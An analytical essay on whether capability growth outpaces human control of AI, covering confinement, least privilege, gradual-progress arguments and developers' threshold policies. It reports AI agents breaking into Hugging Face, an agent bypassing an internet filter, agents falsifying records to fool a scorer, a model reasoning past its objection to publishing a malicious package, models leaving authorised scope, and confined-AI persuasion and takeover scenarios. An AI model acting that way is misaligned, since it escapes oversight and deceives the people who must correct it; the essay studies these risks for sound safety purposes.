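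Automated laboratories can also produce errors quickly. In 2023 a robotic laboratory at Berkeley reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, but chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of them was new. So far, automation has brought the largest gains where a machine can measure the result within hours and the measurement needs little interpretation.

### The limits don't apply equally to every task

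The need for experiments therefore hinders a system trying to invent a drug or a new weapon much more than one trying to break into computers, because software responds in seconds and an attacker can often practise on a copy of the target program. OpenAI's agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than a day.

Constraints from people may also fail when they matter most. Amodei remarks that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster. A misaligned one might, so people can't count on laws and approval procedures, such as the clinical trials required before a drug is sold, to slow it down as they slow down a company that obeys them.

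Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), restates their view that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. On this view, people should worry less about how fast capability grows. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI was only testing. A test with tools and a route to the internet could reasonably be called a kind of deployment, but then the safeguards for deployment have to start during training and testing.

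*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that gradual early effects don't make AI comparable to earlier technologies. The reasoning is fair, since slow adoption can be followed by fast adoption. But it doesn't refute the specific speed limits, which would slow many uses of AI even if the comparison with electricity were wrong.

### Can people confine a capable system?

People can try to control a capable system's motives or its power. Narayanan and Kapoor think many writers on superintelligence have given up too early on limiting a system's power. The most extreme way to limit it is to cut the system off from everything except a person who asks it questions.

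In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "Oracle AI", an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Its operators can keep it on an isolated computer and reset it after each answer, so it can't carry out a plan over many conversations. But its answers still affect the world through the people who read them.

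The effect an AI system's answer can have depends partly on how much information the answer can contain. A system that may only say yes or no has two possible outputs, but 20 such answers allow about a million combinations, and a page of text allows far more. A 10,000-line program is more useful than any of these, but if the operator runs it without understanding it, the system has in effect gained all the access the program has. The operator can keep the system confined by accepting only short or easily checked answers, but this gives up much of what the system could do. The restriction works better in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof, than in running a company, where nobody can check a strategy except by trying it.

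The operator may also be open to persuasion. In 2002 Yudkowsky twice played a confined AI in a text conversation and talked the other player into letting him out. He never published the conversations, so this is weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence participants who were paid for correct quiz answers. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders, even when it argued for wrong answers that cost participants money. The stakes were small and the human persuaders had no special training, but the result is a reason not to rely only on the operator's ability to resist persuasion.

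Few people now propose isolating commercial systems completely, but their access can still be limited to varying degrees. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. They also recommend circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, monitoring by people or simpler AI systems, and designs that make actions reversible. Like Gwern, they expect competition to discourage having a person approve every action.

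Least privilege also takes time to set up and can make agents fail at their tasks. The agent that moves a dentist's appointment could have a tool that only sends messages to the surgery and reads its replies. It would then fail if the surgery answered from another address, and someone would have to set up different permissions for the next errand. If this takes five minutes per task, an office that gives its agents 50 different tasks a day would spend more than four hours a day setting permissions, compared with five minutes once to give every agent access to the whole email account.

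### How much access do agents have?

The best public data on agents' tools come from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software that Anthropic published in November 2024. *How Are AI Agents Used? Evidence from 177,000 MCP Tools* (2026) examined tools that developers had published up to February 2026. It separated tools that only read or analyse information from "action" tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Over 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of total use. Most of them served medium-stakes work such as editing files, but some could make payments. Software development accounted for 67 percent of the tools and 90 percent of downloads. Public counts leave out companies' private tools, so these figures may not reflect what agents in banks or hospitals can do.

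The credentials behind these tools are often poorly protected. In 2025 the security company Astrix examined more than 5,000 MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools. It found that 88 percent needed credentials and 53 percent relied on fixed keys, which typically keep working until someone changes them. Only 8.5 percent used OAuth, a method that can give software limited and temporary access. Long-lived keys would be useful to an agent seeking more access. Astrix has an interest in the result because it sells products that address this problem.

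Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) is more reassuring about what agents do with their access. Anthropic had Claude classify about a million tool uses by its customers' agents. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. Claude could see only part of how each customer had set up its agent, so it may have misjudged how closely people were watching.

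The same study found that people give agents more freedom as they get used to them. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. This approach works only if users notice a bad action before it does damage.

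Firms have been slower to rely on agents than these figures might suggest. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23 percent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39 percent said it was experimenting with one. But no more than 10 percent were expanding the use of agents in any single function, such as marketing or finance. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a similar pattern for generative AI as a whole. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

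Slow adoption limits how much the economy depends on AI, but not how much access an individual agent has. An agent with an administrator's password can do serious damage even in a country where most firms have no agents.

### Does competition erode the limits?

Someone decides whether an agent can read a company's email, and that decision depends partly on who pays if something goes wrong. Suppose broad access saves a company $100 a week per agent but causes $150 a week in expected damage. The company bears $30 of that damage, and its customers and other people bear the rest. The company gains $70 a week by granting access, although the combined result for the company and everyone else is a $50 loss. Competitors that refuse access will have higher costs. If courts or regulators make the company pay for all the damage, it loses $50 a week by granting access and has good reason to stop.

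Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can reduce safety, as it did among steamboat operators and meatpackers in the 19th century, but they think regulation has a good record of preventing this. They also expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to make business sense. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was the most cautious of the companies they compare and became a leader. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

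Liability and licensing are easier to apply to self-driving cars than to AI agents, though. A crash is visible, the police can usually identify the car, and a regulator can revoke the operator's licence. An agent's mistake may go unnoticed, as some of Claude's break-ins did, and a business generally needs no licence to give an agent a password. Regulators would have to make such incidents visible before liability or licensing could work as well for agents as it did for cars.

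Developers have another reason to widen access. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan argued that AI can't get much further by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. If he is right, a developer that isolates its systems loses some of the experience it needs to improve them, so the speed limits that he and Kapoor describe give developers an incentive to connect agents to more of the world.

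People can also withdraw access after granting it, often within minutes. But a company that has reorganised its work around agents, and no longer employs people who can do that work, will find it expensive to cut the agents off, even if it has good reason to. Similarly, the factories that gained most from electricity were those rebuilt around it, and they would have been the hardest to convert back to steam.

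## Does gradual progress leave time to keep control?

People can withdraw an AI system's access only if they find out in time that they should. Many researchers expect gradual progress to give people enough time. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, a new kind of failure should first appear in a mild form, and developers can find its cause and fix it before they build the next system.

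Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, sets out this reasoning in *Continuity Assumptions* (2022). If progress has no true jumps, there will be in-between systems, such as a model that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Kulveit imagines developers who test a model for deception throughout its training. Its deception won't go from hopeless to undetectable in one training step, so they would see clumsy attempts first and have reason to slow down or stop. Researchers can also experiment on such a model, and its behaviour may convince people who doubted the danger.

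Kulveit adds that gradual progress isn't necessarily safe. The warning helps only if someone notices it and corrects the fault before the next system arrives. One commenter on his essay objected that a misaligned model might pretend to stop improving at about human level until it was much stronger. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR found that current agents have already falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, so developers can't assume that a model has stopped improving because its test scores have stopped rising.

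### Small steps with large effects

A skill can improve gradually while its consequences change abruptly. Suppose an AI system runs on rented computers without its developer's permission, at a cost of $100 a day. If it earns $95 a day online, it eventually runs out of money and stops. A slightly better version that earns $105 can keep running indefinitely and save up for a second copy, though a test of earning ability would show a gain of only about 10 percent. The weaker version's earnings are a warning only to someone who knows that the system needs $100 a day to keep running.

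Safety methods may also stop working above some level of capability. Nate Soares of MIRI called this the "sharp left turn" in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point carry over to many fields outside its training, and that the good behaviour it learned in training will carry over less well. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people invented contraception once they could reason well about almost anything.

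Nobody has observed such a turn, but it would be hard to rule out in advance, because Soares claims that tests on weaker systems stop being informative. Claude Mythos 5 did something milder when it reasoned its way past its own objection to publishing a malicious package. Better reasoning may give a model more ways around a rule it has learned. But the newest model in Anthropic's incidents behaved better than the oldest, so there is no sign yet that safety training weakens as models improve.

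Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people would get no second try after the worst kind of AI failure. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. In their view, developers can safely test an AI system only while it lacks the means to overpower them. The first system that has the means is also the first real trial, and if that trial fails, nobody will be able to learn from it.

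Gradual progress does not remove this difficulty. Another commenter on Kulveit's essay pointed out that today's system may be only very slightly better than yesterday's and still be the first that could take a catastrophic action. No earlier test could have included that action. Kulveit replied that people should aim to keep the world in its current state, where no single AI system can do that much damage. This would let people try again after a failure, but defenders would have to keep up in every field at once. The commenter doubted that they could, because they have to obey laws and can't fully trust their own AI systems, while a system out of control faces neither restriction.

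Dividing progress into smaller steps helps only if each step is safer. Five large steps, each with an 8 percent chance of an irreversible failure, carry a total risk of 34 percent. Twenty small steps, each with a 2 percent chance, carry almost the same total risk, 33 percent. Any gain in safety has to come from what developers learn and change between steps.

So far, every known failure, including the attack on Hugging Face, has allowed a second try.

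### Losing control without a visible failure

Paul Christiano expects gradual progress but still thinks people could lose control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he described AI systems that become very good at improving whatever people can measure. For example, a police force might use them to reduce reported crime without reducing actual crime. As these systems manage more of society, the measured results keep improving, while people gradually lose the ability to tell what is going on or to change course. This may happen without any single event that serves as a warning. Christiano also described a faster ending, in which AI systems behave well only while doing so serves them, then all fail together during a crisis.

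The same thing could happen in business, as Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation. Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, describes people who are chief executives on paper but have to let AI make all the decisions because every competitor does. Narayanan thinks the world is heading that way over decades, but he isn't sure it is a safety risk, and he compares it to companies' dependence on the internet. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that can't work without the internet still decides for itself what to sell.

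Kulveit also thinks it is possible that people as a whole will end up powerless even if developers align individual systems almost perfectly. Testing each system before release would not prevent that, because no single system would be at fault.

### Will anyone see it coming?

Cotra and Narayanan disagree mainly about how much warning people will get. Narayanan expects progress to be continuous, partly by default and partly because researchers can choose to measure it well. He thinks people should assume that any model can escape and copy itself, and build defences that grow stronger as models do. If weak models spread first, defenders get practice, whereas a policy that tries to prevent all spread could leave the world facing a very strong model without any.

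Cotra doubts defenders' plan to use some AI systems against others, because misaligned systems might cooperate with one another. She also fears that companies will use AI mostly to develop better AI, so that its effects on the outside world come late and all at once.

Cotra tests Narayanan's position with an imagined trial in which AI systems succeed in talking secondary school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hopes that earlier tests would show the danger approaching, and he would rather control the materials than AI development. But he could support some kind of pause if the evidence were compelling and openly available models were not just as capable. Cotra answers that people might then wish they had restricted open models two years earlier. Narayanan doubts that governments can impose such restrictions because of speculative risks without losing legitimacy. He asks those who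 want early restrictions to name an observable sign that the danger is growing. In cybersecurity, for example, he would look for a shift in advantage from defenders to attackers. He regrets that the US defence research agency DARPA never repeated its 2016 contest between automated hacking and defence systems.

Cotra and Narayanan come closest to agreement on transparency. Narayanan tells Cotra that his views would change substantially if outsiders could see AI systems inside the companies reaching the level of team leaders and moving significant amounts of money. Anthropic has since published some of this information. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude led less than 1 percent of the company's measured AI research in February 2026 and 26 percent by August. "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a general instruction, with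 people overseeing it, which is well short of leading a team. The sign that Cotra and Narayanan wanted to watch for has partly appeared, and most of the change took only six months.

### How far capability grows during a response

If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) during a response that takes t months. The table uses METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for its time horizon, 3.6 months, and its older estimate, 7 months.

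| Response | Time taken | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model before release | 6 weeks | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Waiting for a half-yearly risk report | 6 months | 3.2× | 1.8× |
| Waiting for an annual report | 12 months | 10× | 3.3× |
| Passing a law | 18 months | 32× | 5.9× |

At either rate, a six-week evaluation finishes while the model it tested is still close to the best available, but a law that takes 18 months will be out of date if legislators design it around the models they saw at the start. Bengio and colleagues had this problem with the International AI Safety Report. They published the first edition in January 2025 and issued an update in October because reasoning models had since gone from a recent development to everyday tools.

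Rearranging the formula gives the time left to respond after a warning sign. If the sign appears when systems have 1/k of the dangerous level of capability, people have d × log₂(k) months. A warning at a quarter of the dangerous level gives them about seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one. To leave time for a law that takes 18 months, the warning has to come at about a sixth of the dangerous level at the slower rate and at 1/32 of it at the faster one.

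Danger doesn't rise in proportion to time horizon, so this arithmetic can't measure it. A system that can do tasks 32 times as long may be no more dangerous, or it may have crossed several thresholds like the one in the rental example.

The arithmetic also depends on a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, capability would grow nearly a hundredfold in 18 months instead of 32-fold. Davidson, who helped estimate how strongly AI research could speed itself up, told Transformer for *When AI starts writing itself* that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks emerge. With automated research, progress would be fastest during that period.

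Control of a new model also matters before the public sees it, because developers use it internally first. An evaluation before release can therefore come months after the model has begun work inside the company.

Other omissions make the table too pessimistic. Legislators can write rules that don't depend on a particular level of capability, such as a duty to report serious incidents, and these remain useful as models improve. AI can also speed up safety research. Anthropic estimates conservatively that about 6 percent of the computation it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. If AI speeds up all research equally, safety work keeps its share. But people still need time to understand the results and agree on what to do, and faster models do little to shorten parliamentary debates.

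### Tying safeguards to measured capability

AI companies try to avoid slow case-by-case decisions by adopting threshold policies. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, tests its models for it, and promises safeguards if a model has it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 as the first of its kind. Other developers then voluntarily adopted their own. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that, in a 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic promised new security measures before releasing any model that could help a moderately resourced state develop chemical and biological weapons.

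Such a policy needs a forecast, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company needs nine months to secure its models against theft by a foreign government. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 5.7-fold in that time, so the company has to start when its models are at less than a fifth of the dangerous level. The measurement may also be too low. The top of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate. To allow for both the growth and an error that large, the company should start at about a thirtieth of the dangerous level.

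A margin that wide means paying for expensive safeguards while models still seem harmless, which gives a company a strong incentive to argue that the threshold was badly drawn. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects developers to make that argument if a model technically crosses a threshold but looks safe, and to act if a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, their judgement at the time matters more than the written rule.

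To keep its thresholds ahead of its models, Anthropic promised in its 2023 policy to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete reported that the company had not kept this promise. Anthropic said that a later revision had replaced the 2023 wording and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete reported that the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had originally promised were still missing.

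### OpenAI's seven months

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a launched model as High on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). At METR's latest general rate, capability would grow less than fourfold in that time. A legislature that began work in February on a law that takes 18 months to make would still have had 11 months to go.

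The framework did have some effect. OpenAI announced in August that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and when it released the model in September, it limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. But safeguards that apply at release would not have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, which came mostly from an unreleased model.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy and its early-warning line

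Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies on a published roadmap of safety plans and on risk reports every three to six months, and it lets senior executives and the board block large advances. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change any part of it at any time.

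A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that pauses alone may only hand its lead to a less careful one. But a threshold policy was attractive because a measurement would trigger a response automatically, and the new version drops this automatic response in the case that matters most.

Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research shows how hard a line can be to apply even when a company keeps it. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects two years of progress in one year, relative to the pace without significant AI help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's statements.

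| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 July | METR later considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by this date |
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened, and that it may "imminently meet" the threshold |
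| 10 November | It announces that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the line by July. If it had, the acknowledgement came nearly four months late, which is about how long the AI time horizon that METR measures takes to double.

The answer depends on how one interprets a short period of data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who attributes part of the rise to a one-off jump from the much larger training run behind Mythos. Ord gets an acceleration of only 1.4 times, well below the line. Cotra, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's November report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed that line.

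Anthropic's decision to rely on expectations was sensible. Test scores reflect past research, so a company that waits for them will respond late. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's report.

Reaching a threshold also has to lead to action. Anthropic had planned that, by the time it reached this threshold, it would make its models much harder to steal and monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In the November filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. It had also set out some stronger measures for the whole industry to take, and it does not commit to taking them alone.

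### How good is the evidence behind the thresholds?

Developers mostly test their own models, and outside reviewers have found faults in how they do it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated research and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from the models was very low, but largely because of evidence that appeared after the report. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

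*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's second report, states that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated by August. When a model passes every test, the developer cannot tell how far above the threshold it is. Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

The same report disclosed that a gap in one of the filters against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about eightfold in eleven months. Even a policy that sets the right threshold can fail if nobody checks that the safeguard works.

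### What the 2026 warnings changed

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings in May and June, but it responded to the July attack within weeks. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped its hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

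These measures did not prevent the next escape. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It promised not to resume training until it was confident in additional safeguards. Its researchers still used agents heavily in October, so the pause can't have covered all its models.

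The strongest case of a warning leading to correction came at the end of September, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had planned to release it in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). As the argument from gradual progress predicts, the developers recognised the fault from earlier incidents and held the model back before customers could use it.

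Companies have also expanded their monitoring. Business Today reports that about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system checked each action before the agent carried it out. The system blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' records afterwards and referred about 50 urgent cases a week to people. These figures come from Anthropic and don't include bad actions that both systems missed.

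There is much less evidence that anyone has slowed down. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports his warning that self-improving AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump opposed it. The Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

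Anthropic let METR examine its research and has promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. McCandlish also promised new safety and security measures in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. But Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before it announced that it had met its early-warning threshold. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had also committed $900.9 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing.

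Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together, so none of this directly contradicts his call. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down alone. On his reading, its main business plan is to have AI develop better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

The warnings of 2026 led companies to correct particular systems, usually after an incident, and some corrections lasted only until the next incident. The warnings have not yet slowed the industry as a whole. The pauses were short relative to the pace of growth. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 9 percent in two weeks, and a company that pauses only its own training can't stop its competitors' progress.

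Corrections may become more expensive the longer a company waits. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. In *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (NPR, 2026), legal experts say that concern for the share price could affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. An independent trust can appoint four of the company's seven directors, which is meant to protect its mission, but the co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School gives the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Founders and employees, who now own shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars, could unite against the trust to prevent the delay.
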